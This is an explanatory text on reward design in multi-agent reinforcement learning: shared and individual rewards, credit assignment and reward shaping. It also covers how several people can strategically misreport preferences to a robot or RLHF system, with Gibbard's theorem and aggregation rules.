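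The scores in the table come from networks that learned the game from scratch. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tests coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, on OvercookedV2 and finds that they can coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Language models have learned from much of the same human writing, so they may start with shared conventions that separately trained networks lack.

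## Training agents on team and individual rewards together

A designer who can observe every reward no longer has to infer anything, but still has to decide how the agents should learn from several rewards at once. Suppose two robots can lift a heavy box together for a team reward of 4, or each can carry off a small item for an individual reward of 3. A robot that goes to the box alone gets nothing. The designer gives the team reward a weight of w and each robot's own individual reward a weight of 1 − w:

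| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 1's payoff | Robot 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| box | box | 4w | 4w |
| box | small item | 0 | 3(1 − w) |
| small item | box | 3(1 − w) | 0 |
| small item | small item | 3(1 − w) | 3(1 − w) |

Lifting the box together is an equilibrium only if 4w is at least 3(1 − w), which means w must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. Taking small items is an equilibrium for every w below 1, because a robot that goes to the box alone earns nothing. Even at w = 1, when small items are worthless, a robot has no reason to go to the box if its partner ignores it.

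The weight can therefore make cooperation stable, but it can't ensure that the robots learn to cooperate. A higher weight does make them more likely to learn it, because it lowers how sure a robot must be that its partner will be at the box before it should go there itself. That probability must be at least 3(1 − w)/(4w), which is 75% when w is 0.5, 50% when w is 0.6, and 19% when w is 0.8.

Raising w also changes what counts as a good result. The common composite counts the box only once, so it is higher for the box than for two small items only if 4w > 6(1 − w), or w > 0.6. At w = 0.5, each robot's own composite is higher for lifting the box, but the common composite is 2 for the box and 3 for the small items. A designer who raises w only to help the robots coordinate may cause them to lift the box and neglect two items that mattered more.

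Another option is to train each robot partly on its partner's reward. The box game resembles a Stag Hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or forage alone. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) study such games with *prosocial* agents, each of which maximizes (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. They prove that raising either agent's α widens the range of initial beliefs from which the pair learns to cooperate. In the box game with w = 0.5, an α of 0.5 lowers a robot's threshold from 75% to 37.5%.

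One prosocial agent can be enough, because both agents prefer the same equilibrium and the selfish agent will cooperate once its partner does so reliably. In simulations with two agents, making one prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success. With five agents, a single prosocial agent at the center of a star-shaped network helped a lot. When every agent interacted with every other, or when the laziest agent determined the result, even several prosocial agents sometimes made no difference.

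### One sum or two critics

The simplest training method adds the team and individual rewards into a single reward. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists three problems with this, using football as an example. Players who earn points for passes and tackles may pursue those instead of winning. Someone has to tune the weight of each reward in the sum. And if the players split the total equally, one player's penalty for running off the field also disturbs what the others learn.

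Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, add that learning can swing back and forth between the team and individual goals, especially when one reward is much rarer than the other. To address this, their method, DE-MADDPG, changes the *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action and is used to train the policy. In the standard method, MADDPG, each agent has one critic, which takes all agents' observations and actions as input during training. DE-MADDPG uses one shared critic for the team reward and a separate critic for each agent's individual reward. Each update to an agent's policy adds the gradients from the shared critic and that agent's own critic.

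They tested it with four simulated bodyguards escorting a VIP past ten bystanders. The team reward is 0 when the VIP is safe and approaches −1 as the threat grows. Each guard also loses a point for every step it spends too close to the VIP or too far away. The table gives the average team reward per episode, followed by the guards' total distance reward:

| Scenario | MADDPG on the weighted sum | DE-MADDPG | DE-MADDPG with two add-ons |
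|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | −7.59 / −1.44 | −6.27 / −0.30 | −4.87 / −0.41 |
| Random landmarks | −7.67 / −1.46 | −6.34 / −0.22 | −4.43 / −0.15 |
| Street | −3.43 / −1.23 | −2.66 / −0.18 | −2.13 / −0.12 |
| One unruly bystander | −0.12 / −0.20 | −0.07 / −0.31 | −0.07 / −0.11 |

The add-ons are a correction for critics that overestimate rewards and a memory that replays informative experiences more often. MADDPG had neither, so the middle column gives the fairer comparison. In the three harder scenarios, the separate critics account for 41% to 59% of the total gain in team reward. They also improve both rewards at once, which changing the weights alone would be unlikely to do. With the add-ons, DE-MADDPG reached its best performance in the shopping mall within 2,500 episodes, while MADDPG took about 20,000.

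Sheikh and Bölöni's method adds the two directions, which has the same effect as weighting the two rewards equally. The method therefore fixes the weight, although they present its removal as a further advantage. Multiplying the distance penalty by ten would still change how the guards learn to behave. In the box game, using two critics corresponds to w = 0.5, and both equilibria remain. Separate critics make the rewards easier to learn from, but the agents still try to maximize the sum of the two rewards.

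### Two policies for each agent

In *Individual Reward Assisted Team policy learning* (IRAT), Wang and colleagues separate the policies as well, giving each agent an individual policy that learns from frequent individual rewards and a team policy that learns from the rare team reward. During training, only the individual policy acts, and the team policy learns from the resulting experience.

Two penalties keep each agent's team and individual policies similar. Early in training, one penalty draws the team policy toward the individual policy so that it learns basic skills. As this penalty fades, the second grows and draws the individual policy toward behavior that has earned team reward. After training, the agents use only their team policies.

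The experiments include individual rewards that hinder the team. In one task, three agents have to reach a landmark at the same moment, but each earns an individual reward for avoiding collisions. The landmark is smaller than the agents, so they can't succeed without colliding. Agents that learned only from individual rewards became less likely to succeed as training went on. Agents trained with IRAT earned far more team reward than those trained with any alternative, but less individual reward than those trained only on individual rewards.

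In simulated football, the team reward was 1 for each goal, and players earned individual rewards for actions such as good passes and shots. IRAT averaged six goals per game within 5 million training steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Training on goals alone eventually caught up, but training on the sum of the two rewards or with two critics never did. None of the methods taught the players to prefer passing, because dribbling into the box and shooting was enough to beat the scripted opponents.

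IRAT suits individual rewards that a designer added to help agents learn, but not those that represent real preferences or costs, because the final policy's objective doesn't account for them. If lifting glasses wears out a robot's gripper, a robot trained with IRAT could learn early in training to avoid lifting them, then later lift them anyway. The method could also struggle in the box game, because the individual policies would mostly collect small items and the team policies would have nothing to learn from until both robots happened to try the box together.

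### Sharing rewards within a team

*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that each receive the average of their team's rewards. Sharing rewards lets an agent learn to do work that earns rewards only for its teammates. In the game Cleanup, for instance, apples grow only if someone cleans the river, but the game rewards agents for picking apples and not for cleaning. When teammates share rewards, an agent that cleans the river receives part of the reward for the apples its teammates pick.

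In a large team, however, an agent's own actions have little influence on the team's average reward. If the members' rewards vary independently and by similar amounts, the correlation between one agent's reward and the average is 1/√n in a team of n agents, or 0.71 for two agents and 0.35 for eight. Radke and colleagues prove that the shared reward carries less and less information about the team's behavior as the team grows, and none in the limit.

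Small teams did best in the experiments. In a simple game where visiting one place makes a reward available in another, a single agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%. Adding more agents after that helped less. In Cleanup, teams of two or four did best. The two cleaners in a team of four each took a different part of the river, but in a team of six, two of the three cleaners worked on the same stretch.

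Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), however, found in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* that agents learning independently in Space Invaders did no worse with a team reward than with individual ones. But there were only two players, and both could see everything and had the same job.

### Difference rewards

Working out which agent's actions earned a team reward is called the *credit assignment problem*. One solution is the difference reward from earlier, which subtracts what the team would have earned had the agent taken a default action. Suppose ten robots clear a room, the team reward is the number of items they remove, and the default is to do nothing. On Monday, one robot removes 3 items and the others 40. On Tuesday, it removes 5 and the others 36. Its difference rewards are

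Monday: 43 − 40 = 3

Tuesday: 41 − 36 = 5

The team reward fell from 43 to 41 even though the robot did better, so a robot trained on the team reward alone would learn the wrong lesson from these two days.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* names two properties that an agent's reward signal should have. The signal is *factored* if the agent can raise it only by raising the team's reward. It is more *learnable* the more it depends on the agent's own action rather than on other agents' actions. The team reward itself is factored but hard to learn from in a large team. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that, in general, no set of signals can be both factored and perfectly learnable for every agent. Difference rewards are always factored and usually much more learnable than the team reward.

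Difference rewards need more care in a task with several steps. Suppose a robot unblocks a doorway, and its partners then carry ten items through. If the designer computes the difference separately at each step, the robot's reward for the partners' step is 10 − 10 = 0, because the doorway is already clear whatever the robot does then. The robot therefore gets no credit for making the delivery possible. The correct comparison is with a rerun of the whole episode in which the doorway stays blocked.

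Such reruns are rarely possible with physical robots, but they are easier with teams of language models. A transcript can contain everything needed to resume a conversation, and *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses this in a method called C3. The method goes back to a decision, tries other messages, and lets the team finish from each one. If the transcript is the complete state, this gives an unbiased estimate of what the original message was worth.

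The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes a drawback of C3: it needs more computation as the transcript gets longer and the number of messages grows. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) assigns the same kind of credit to keep agents from free-riding on their teammates' work, but describes full reruns as too computationally demanding for long texts. It uses comparisons that need less computation and can often be made from text the team has already produced.

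### Potential-based shaping

*Reward shaping* adds bonuses for intermediate progress so that agents do not have to wait for a rare final reward. A poorly chosen bonus can encourage the wrong behavior. For example, if a robot earns 1.8 points each time it arrives at the box, it can collect points by walking back and forth.

Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving every state a score, Φ, and paying agent i

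F_i = γΦ_i(s′) − Φ_i(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. Suppose the score is 2 beside the box and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. The robot gets 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 for arriving. If it leaves on the next step, it gets 0 − 2 = −2, which discounting reduces to −1.8, so the visit earns nothing overall. A longer stay also adds up to zero.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves that such bonuses leave the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged, even if every agent has a different score Φ. It also proves that any other bonus that depends only on the states before and after a step changes the equilibria of at least one game. Φ must be 0 when the task ends, since otherwise the agents would have a reason to prefer one ending over another.

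The bonus must also use the same γ as the learning algorithm. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used 1 for the bonus and, in most experiments, 0.95 for learning. In the box example, arriving and leaving would then earn 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, a small incentive to go back and forth. *SAT-MARL* found that the mismatch made a negligible difference in practice.

Shaping that preserves the equilibria can still affect which one the agents reach. A high score beside the box could bring both robots there early in training, while a high score beside the small items could draw them away from it. *SAT-MARL* warns that shaping can raise or lower performance. Wang and colleagues go further, saying that potential-based methods cannot guide agents to the optimal policy in practice.

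Designers can also change the score during training. *MARS-RA* (2026) turns changing estimates of each agent's contribution into potentials, so that errors in the estimates don't alter the goal. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combining potentials with difference rewards can speed up learning without changing the equilibria. A simpler option is to fade the bonus out. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) does this when training artificial teammates, reducing the bonus to zero over the first 15 million steps.

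### When a signal changes the goal

If a per-agent signal never changes how an agent ranks its own policies, whatever the other agents do, it affects only the speed of learning. Difference rewards meet this condition, as Garrido-Merchán proved, and potential-based bonuses do too because they add the same total to every policy. Most other signals change the agent's goal while they are in use.

| Training signal | What the agents finally maximize |
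|---|---|
| Weighted sum, or two critics | The team reward plus their own individual reward |
| IRAT | The team reward |
| Equal sharing within a team | The members' average reward |
| Difference reward | The team reward |
| Potential-based bonus | The same reward as without the bonus |
| Bonus that fades to zero | The original reward, starting from habits that the bonus taught |

Individual rewards should not change the agents' goal if they are only meant to help the agents learn. If they represent what a person wants or the resources a robot uses, the trained agents should keep pursuing them.

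A signal that preserves the goal leaves the bad equilibria in place. With w = 1 in the box game, a robot whose partner takes a small item has a difference reward of 0 wherever it goes, so it learns nothing about the value of lifting the box together. To remove the small-item equilibrium, the designer has to change the rewards themselves, for example by giving a robot a reward just for going to the box.

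### Learned credit

Writing a good potential or rerunning episodes takes work, so several methods learn each agent's signal instead. An early example, *LIIR* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2019), learns an extra reward for each agent and adjusts it to increase the team's reward.

The method in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* learns potentials from a language model, which compares pairs of states from one agent's point of view and judges which is better for the team. A network turns these rankings into a score, and the agent's reward for a step is the rise in its score. The model is prompted to assume that the teammate will take the best action. In the box game, this means assuming that the partner will be at the box, so both robots would earn credit for going there. The assumption therefore helps with coordination as well as credit assignment.

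In one test, two agents had to press two switches to open a door. Agents trained on GPT-4o's rankings of states learned the best behavior faster than agents trained on hand-written rewards, but agents trained on a much smaller model's rankings didn't learn a useful policy. It helps to have the model rank each pair of states several times, because when its answers conflict, the two states get similar scores and the reward shrinks toward zero. This doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time. With four simulated rankings per pair, each 80% accurate, the agents reached the best possible result.

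The guarantee for potential-based shaping does not fully apply here because the formula omits γ and always gives 0 to an agent that stays still. If a teammate's move lowers a waiting agent's score, the waiting agent gets no penalty but still earns a reward for raising the score again, so these rewards need not cancel out.

*Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) introduces IMAP, which learns a reward for each step using only the final outcomes of episodes and no language model. It compares pairs of episodes and fits these rewards so that the more successful episode gets a higher total. The team's reward at each step is a weighted sum of parts, one for each agent, and each agent learns mainly from its own part.

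An agent that considers only its own part may ignore how its actions affect the others' later rewards, as with the robot and the doorway. Bui and colleagues prove this does not matter in a one-step task. In longer tasks, they bound the error by how much the mismatch between two of the learned estimates varies from state to state. The bound assumes every update uses the complete return, but the updates in their experiments relied partly on the critic's estimates, as is common.

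The learned reward may also differ from the true one, because a comparison records which episode did better but not by how much. Suppose a steady policy always earns 5, while a risky one earns 6 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The steady policy has the higher average, 5 against 3.6. But if IMAP scored outcomes of 6, 5 and 0 as 1, 0 and −1, the risky policy would have the higher average, 0.2 against 0.

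IMAP nevertheless had the highest average result in all nine scenarios of a StarCraft-based battle benchmark and in four robot-control tasks. In a lighter version of the battle game, it came first in two of three scenarios. These results measure the original outcomes, so any errors in the learned reward did not prevent the agents from doing well.

### Swarms of language-model agents

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, train teams of language-model agents without any per-agent credit. The agents are copies of one model with no assigned roles. They work at the same time and decide for themselves when to send or read messages. Every member receives the same reward,

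R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's text allowance used)

where S is 1 if at least one agent gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A successful team that uses half its allowance earns 0.875, and a team that fails earns 0 however little it writes.

The reward uses the best individual result instead of the sum because a sum would give a large team a higher reward just for being large. Under this rule, extra agents raise the reward only if they help the team succeed or use less text. The reward also avoids the average, which would reward each agent for being right itself and so encourage the agents to solve the problem separately and then argue until they agree.

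During training, eight teams attempt the same problem. The method reinforces everything that members of the better-scoring teams wrote and discourages what the other teams wrote. For behavior common to successful and failed teams, these two effects roughly cancel out, so over many problems the method reinforces the useful habits.

In one task, each of four agents receives a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the complete sorted list. Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams whose members were rewarded only for their own correct list. Sending a number uses text and helps only the sender's teammates, so agents with individual rewards learned to read messages before sending any, and many eventually sent nothing. Getting them to cooperate required changing the reward, unlike in the box game, where cooperation can be an equilibrium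 that the agents fail to find.

The task also makes credit assignment unusually easy, because the team reward doesn't have to be divided among the agents. The team fails if any one number is missing, so in a successful team each agent's difference reward for sharing its number equals the whole team reward. Jha and colleagues also trained with only four agents, which avoids much of the noise that Radke and colleagues found in larger teams. The trained agents kept their advantage over the individually rewarded ones in teams of up to twelve, but every method did poorly with sixteen.

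In another task, the agents search a maze of rooms, and the team succeeds as soon as one of them finds the exit. Individual rewards worked about as well as the shared reward here, because any agent can reach the exit alone and a teammate's report helps it do so. Jha and colleagues argue for the shared reward when designers don't know which kind of task the agents will face. Their evidence comes from small models and a single training run for each condition.

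## Several people who each know only their own reward

Jha and colleagues got their agents to share information by changing the agents' rewards. A robot's designer can't change the rewards of the people the robot works for, and if those people want different things, some of them may gain by misleading the robot.

In the *multi-principal assistance game* of Fickinger and colleagues, one robot acts for N people, its principals, who each pursue only their own private reward. Each person first demonstrates what they want by doing the task themselves. The robot then tries to maximize an aggregate of their rewards, W(R_1, ..., R_N), which is usually the sum.

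With one person, this is an ordinary assistance game, in which the person benefits from teaching the robot their reward. Two agents with private preferences also have no reason to lie about them if both maximize the same total. The people here do not maximize the same total, so they may have a reason to lie.

Suppose a robot has an hour to clean. Ann would like it to spend 35 minutes in the kitchen, and Ben would like 20. Each person's reward falls by the square of the difference, in minutes, between their ideal and the time the robot spends there. The average of the two ideals maximizes the sum of their rewards, so the robot averages the kitchen times they demonstrate.

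| Ann shows | Ben shows | Robot's time in the kitchen | Ann's reward | Ben's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 20 | 27.5 | −56.25 | −56.25 | −112.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 35 | 0 | −225 | −225 |
| 50 | 0 | 25 | −100 | −25 | −125 |
| 60 | 0 | 30 | −25 | −100 | −125 |

If Ben is honest, Ann can get exactly what she wants by exaggerating. If Ben exaggerates too, they end up at the two extremes, where neither gains by changing alone. The sum is only a little lower than with honest demonstrations, but the robot learns much less, because Ann would now show 60 minutes whether her ideal was 35 or 55.

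### Gibbard's theorem

Averaging is only one possible rule. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) studies such rules as *game forms*, which specify the outcome of each combination of moves but not what the outcomes are worth to the players. A game form is *straightforward* if every player, whatever their rewards, has a move that is best no matter what the others do.

A robot that learns from demonstrations fits this description. The moves are the demonstrations, and the outcome is what the robot does afterward, possibly with some chance involved. Fickinger and colleagues therefore apply the theorem that Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, proved for outcomes that involve chance. Every straightforward game form is a lottery over rules of two kinds:

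- *unilateral* rules, under which only one person can influence the outcome
- *duple* rules, which restrict the outcome to a fixed pair

One such lottery is to draw a person at random and do what that person demonstrated. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a demonstration matters only when the person who gave it is drawn. According to *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977), when people submit rankings, a lottery over dictators is the only kind of rule under which nobody gains by misreporting and the outcome is never one that everyone likes less than another.

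The draw can miss a good compromise. Suppose the robot cooks one dinner for Ann and Ben. Curry, pasta and fish are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ann, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. Pasta has the highest total, 0.8, but the draw always selects curry or fish, which each total 0.6.

The theorem covers rules that must work for every possible set of rewards. If a third person, Cara, wants 25 minutes of cleaning in the kitchen, the robot could use the median of the three demonstrations instead of the average. The median is 25, and Ann cannot raise it by showing 60. This works because each person has a single ideal number of minutes and likes the result less the further it is from that ideal. Fickinger and colleagues argue that rewards for real tasks often have several separate peaks.

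The theorem also does not imply that everyone always gains by lying. In Fickinger and colleagues' grid experiments, a simulated person did best with an honest demonstration when the other person's reward overlapped with theirs, but did better by exaggerating when the other person wanted something unrelated.

### Computing the best exaggeration

People might stay honest if a profitable lie were too hard to find. Fickinger and colleagues show that this offers little protection if the robot applies maximum-entropy IRL to everyone's pooled demonstrations. The robot then collects, on average, the same feature totals as the average demonstration. A person who wants the robot to collect the totals φ_i* should choose the demonstration τ_i that minimizes

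‖φ(τ_i) − (N φ_i* − Σ φ(τ_j))‖²

where the sum runs over the other people's demonstrations. In other words, take N times your own ideal, subtract what the others show, and get as close to the result as you can. For Ann, this is 2 × 35 − 20 = 50 minutes. In a larger task, finding the demonstration is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Under the formula, people exaggerate more in larger groups, although each person has less influence. If Ann were one of ten people and the other nine all showed 20 minutes, she would need to show 170 to bring the average to the 35 she wants. Showing the maximum of 60 instead of 35 would raise the average only from 21.5 to 24.

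The calculation also requires the others' demonstrations, which a real person would usually have to guess. But Ann does not need an exact figure to know which way to exaggerate.

### Demonstrations with consequences

So far, a false demonstration has cost nothing. If Ann has to clean the kitchen for an hour to make her point, however, her living room stays dirty that day. Fickinger and colleagues include this by letting each person maximize

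β R_i(τ_i) + E[R_i(the robot's behavior)]

where β is now the weight a person puts on the direct results of their own demonstration, and not the rationality coefficient. They call a way of learning *collegial* if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions.

The main result is that every learning rule becomes straightforward if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and β is greater than M. A demonstration worse than the person's best loses at least 1 point, or β after weighting, and the robot's response can't make up for that loss because it is worth at most M.

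This is correct for a single action, but M limits the reward per step. Over T steps, the robot's behavior can be worth up to T × M, so the argument holds only if β > T × M. With ten steps and rewards of up to 5, the threshold is 50 instead of 5. Each person must also have only one best demonstration, since someone with two equally good ones could choose between them strategically without penalty. For rewards that are not whole numbers, the threshold is divided by the smallest gap between a person's best reward and the next best, so near-ties can make it very large. In the grid experiment, honesty became the best choice only when β was above about 100.

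A smaller β still prevents some lies. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara choose a dinner by plurality vote, with ties broken at random. Curry, pasta and fish are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to Ann. Ben votes for pasta and Cara for fish. If Ann votes for curry, the three-way tie is worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for pasta gets her 0.4, so she should do that even though she prefers curry.

Now suppose people vote by cooking and eating the dish themselves, and β is 1. Cooking curry gives Ann 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, while cooking pasta gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she does better by voting honestly. If the dishes were worth 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 to her, she would still gain by cooking pasta (0.84 against 0.78). Fickinger and colleagues find that, among all rewards that add up to 1, the share open to this kind of manipulation falls from 1/3 when β is 0 to 1/9 when β is 1.

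### How much a demonstration matters

By the same geometry, the manipulable share is 1/(3 + 6β) for any β. If Ann cooks once and the robot then cooks a hundred dinners that each matter as much to her as her own, β is 0.01 and the share is 32.7%, close to the maximum of one third. The share falls below 1% only if β is more than 16, which means her own dinner matters over 16 times as much to her as everything the robot does afterward.

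That condition is demanding because people usually train a robot to repeat a job many times. Observing for longer helps, but the observation period has to grow with how long the robot will use what it learns.

Fickinger and colleagues' example of demonstrations without consequences is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within 24 hours, a group of users had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have had consequences for the people making them. Watching people do jobs they care about is probably the most favorable case for learning from demonstrations. Someone paid to compare a language model's answers has much less at stake in each comparison.

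Even people who bear some of the downside may adapt to the learner. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. They told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and gave them different accounts of what information the algorithm used. Participants who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. Expecting recommendations also changed behavior on almost every measure, including how long people listened.

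In a survey afterward, nearly half reported adapting their behavior on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar recommendations.

These listeners wanted better recommendations for themselves, so their behavior is closer to teaching than to the conflict between Ann and Ben. Pressing a button also takes almost no effort. The experiment shows that people think about what a learner will conclude, and that a small hint about the algorithm is enough to change what they do, but it doesn't show how many would misrepresent their preferences when doing so would harm a stranger.

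### Several people operating one robot

In an earlier version of the game, the people take turns operating the robot. Each turn, the robot either lets one person choose among several options or chooses one itself. Each person knows their own reward for each option, but the robot sees only which option the person picks.

Even honest people can leave this robot with too little information. In the dinner example, Ann always picks curry and Ben always picks fish. However long the robot watches, it learns only their favorites and not that both would accept pasta as a second choice, so it loses 0.1 per person per dinner compared with choosing pasta. Knowing the favorite would be enough if there were only one person.

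Strategic people lose reward by lying persistently if the trial period is long. Suppose a person's favorite option is worth 0.6 and every other option is worth at least 0.2 less. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if this person has more than 30 turns and the robot then acts once, any strategy that picks the favorite less than 90% of the time is worse than always picking it. Each lie loses at least 0.2, so more than three lies lose over 0.6, which is more than the robot's one action can be worth. If the robot acts a hundred times, the same result requires more than 3,000 turns.

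Plurality voting makes the requirement easier to meet. If the robot records only the option each person picks most often, a liar has to pick something else at least half the time to change the record. In the same example, seven turns are enough for one robot action.

To learn second choices as well, the robot can carry out each person's choice only the first time they pick it. Someone who prefers rewards sooner will then pick options in order of preference, starting with their favorite. The robot gives an option 1/t points for being a person's t-th choice, and finally picks an option with probability proportional to its points. With m options, the best possible total reward is at most on the order of √(m log m) times the average total from the method's final choice. This guarantee is loose, but the method avoids cases where a good compromise never appears in the data. The drawback is that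 people spend some of their turns on options they don't much like.

### Feedback on language models

Developers often train language models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. When people disagree, fitting one reward model to all their choices combines their preferences as a vote would.

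Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that the learned reward ranks responses by their *Borda score* when comparisons are unlimited and the reward model is unrestricted. The Borda score, which comes from a voting rule, is the probability that a random person prefers a response to a random alternative. This ranking favors responses that many people find acceptable over those that a narrower majority supports.

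A Borda ranking is easy to manipulate. Suppose three people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods designed for people with different preferences are also vulnerable to misreported preferences. In one example, which can be read as a choice between two response styles, one person cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. The first style scores 1/2 on both, and the second scores 3/4 for brevity and 0 for warmth. The first style has the higher total, 1 compared with 3/4, so it wins if both people are honest. If the person who likes brevity pretends to dislike warmth, the second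 style wins and their reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

They also prove that a single strategic person can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But with k people, any method under which everyone does best by being honest can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible total reward. Suppose each person has a different favorite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and everyone values one further option at nearly 1. A random dictator, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random, gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give nearly k.

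Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favorable result for honest reporting. They model a series of separate questions with two possible answers each, where each person's total reward is the sum over the questions. Under a majority vote on each question, nobody can gain by voting against their own preference, and exaggeration has no effect because only the direction of a vote counts. The 1/k bound comes from a single choice among many options. A language model that writes its own responses also chooses among many options, so the favorable result may not carry over to it.

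They also prove that a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons gives people the same expected reward as drawing one labeler for each question and following that person's choice, provided the mix of questions is the same in training and use. If the labelers make no errors, honesty is also their best policy. The Borda example has a different result because its model always picks the winner, while the model here answers each question in proportion to the votes. Halpern and colleagues point out that strong optimization can turn a small difference in learned reward into a large change in what the model does.

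Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a rule that estimates each person's weight on every feature of a response and takes the median for each feature. The rule then picks the policy that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the data. If policies can vary each feature independently, the possible gain from lying shrinks toward zero as each person provides more comparisons.

They also conclude that the total approaches the best possible as more people take part, but their proof assumes that the median approaches the average. That assumption fails when preferences are lopsided. Suppose nine people in ten each gain 1 point from "no", and the tenth gains 10 from "yes". For every ten people, "yes" gives a total of 10 points and "no" gives 9, so "yes" is the best answer. But the median and a majority vote both give "no" however many people there are, and a random dictator chooses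 "no" 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such cases can make a random dictatorship arbitrarily bad. However, it lost only a limited part of the best total on their four datasets of human choices, which concerned kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses.

Payments can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training methods based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the loss that their reports cause others. In the example with the two styles, the lie raises the first person's reward by 1/4 but lowers the second person's by 1/2. If the first person had to pay that 1/2, lying would not be worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and the charge also requires converting everyone's rewards into money.

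*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests more detailed feedback and voting rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda. Where Gibbard's theorem applies, such rules can reduce the number of cases where someone benefits from lying, but they can't eliminate them all.

### Sum, minimum or bargain

Even if everyone is honest, the robot needs an aggregate. Suppose it can divide its week in three ways:

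| | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's reward | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben's reward | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | **10** | 9 | 8 |
| Minimum | 0 | 3 | **4** |
| Product | 0 | **18** | 16 |

The sum is highest for X, although Ben gets nothing from it. The minimum is highest for Z, which is best for the worse-off person. The product comes from Nash's theory of bargaining, which multiplies each person's gain over having no agreement. Here we assume that no agreement is worth 0 to both. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) groups such aggregates into one family, the *generalized p-means*, with a parameter p that sets how much the worse-off count.

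A well-known argument for summing the rewards is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Wojtowicz and colleagues cite. If a group's preferences satisfy the usual axioms for decisions under risk, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then it must maximize a weighted sum of their rewards. The theorem does not determine the weights.

A designer can also maximize the sum subject to a floor for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their floor. In their data from 2,387 people who compared language-model responses, the plain sum, pooled RLHF and a random dictatorship each left some people worse off than if the model had answered at random. A floor removed that harm but lowered the average somewhat. Neither a floor nor maximizing the minimum prevents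 lying. Pretending to dislike warmth also works against a robot that maximizes the minimum, if the second person values brevity and warmth equally.

For any aggregate other than a sum, the result depends on whether the robot combines rewards before or after averaging over chance. Suppose a coin toss each week gives either Ann or Ben 10 points and the other nothing. Each averages 5 points a week, so the minimum of the averages is 5, but the minimum in any given week is 0. Combining the averages suits a robot that will repeat the task many times, while a robot that acts once should combine the rewards within each run.

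### Comparing people's scales

All these choices assume that one of Ann's points is worth the same as one of Ben's. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out that multiplying someone's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant, does not change which policy is best for them. So even perfect observation of their best behavior is not enough to determine the scale of their rewards.

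If Ben's rewards in the table were three times as large, the sum would favor Z instead of X, and the minimum would favor Y instead of Z. The product would still favor Y. But if Ben's rewards were each 10 points higher and the zero point stayed where it was, the product would favor X. Bargaining therefore removes the need to choose a unit only if the robot knows what each person would get without an agreement.

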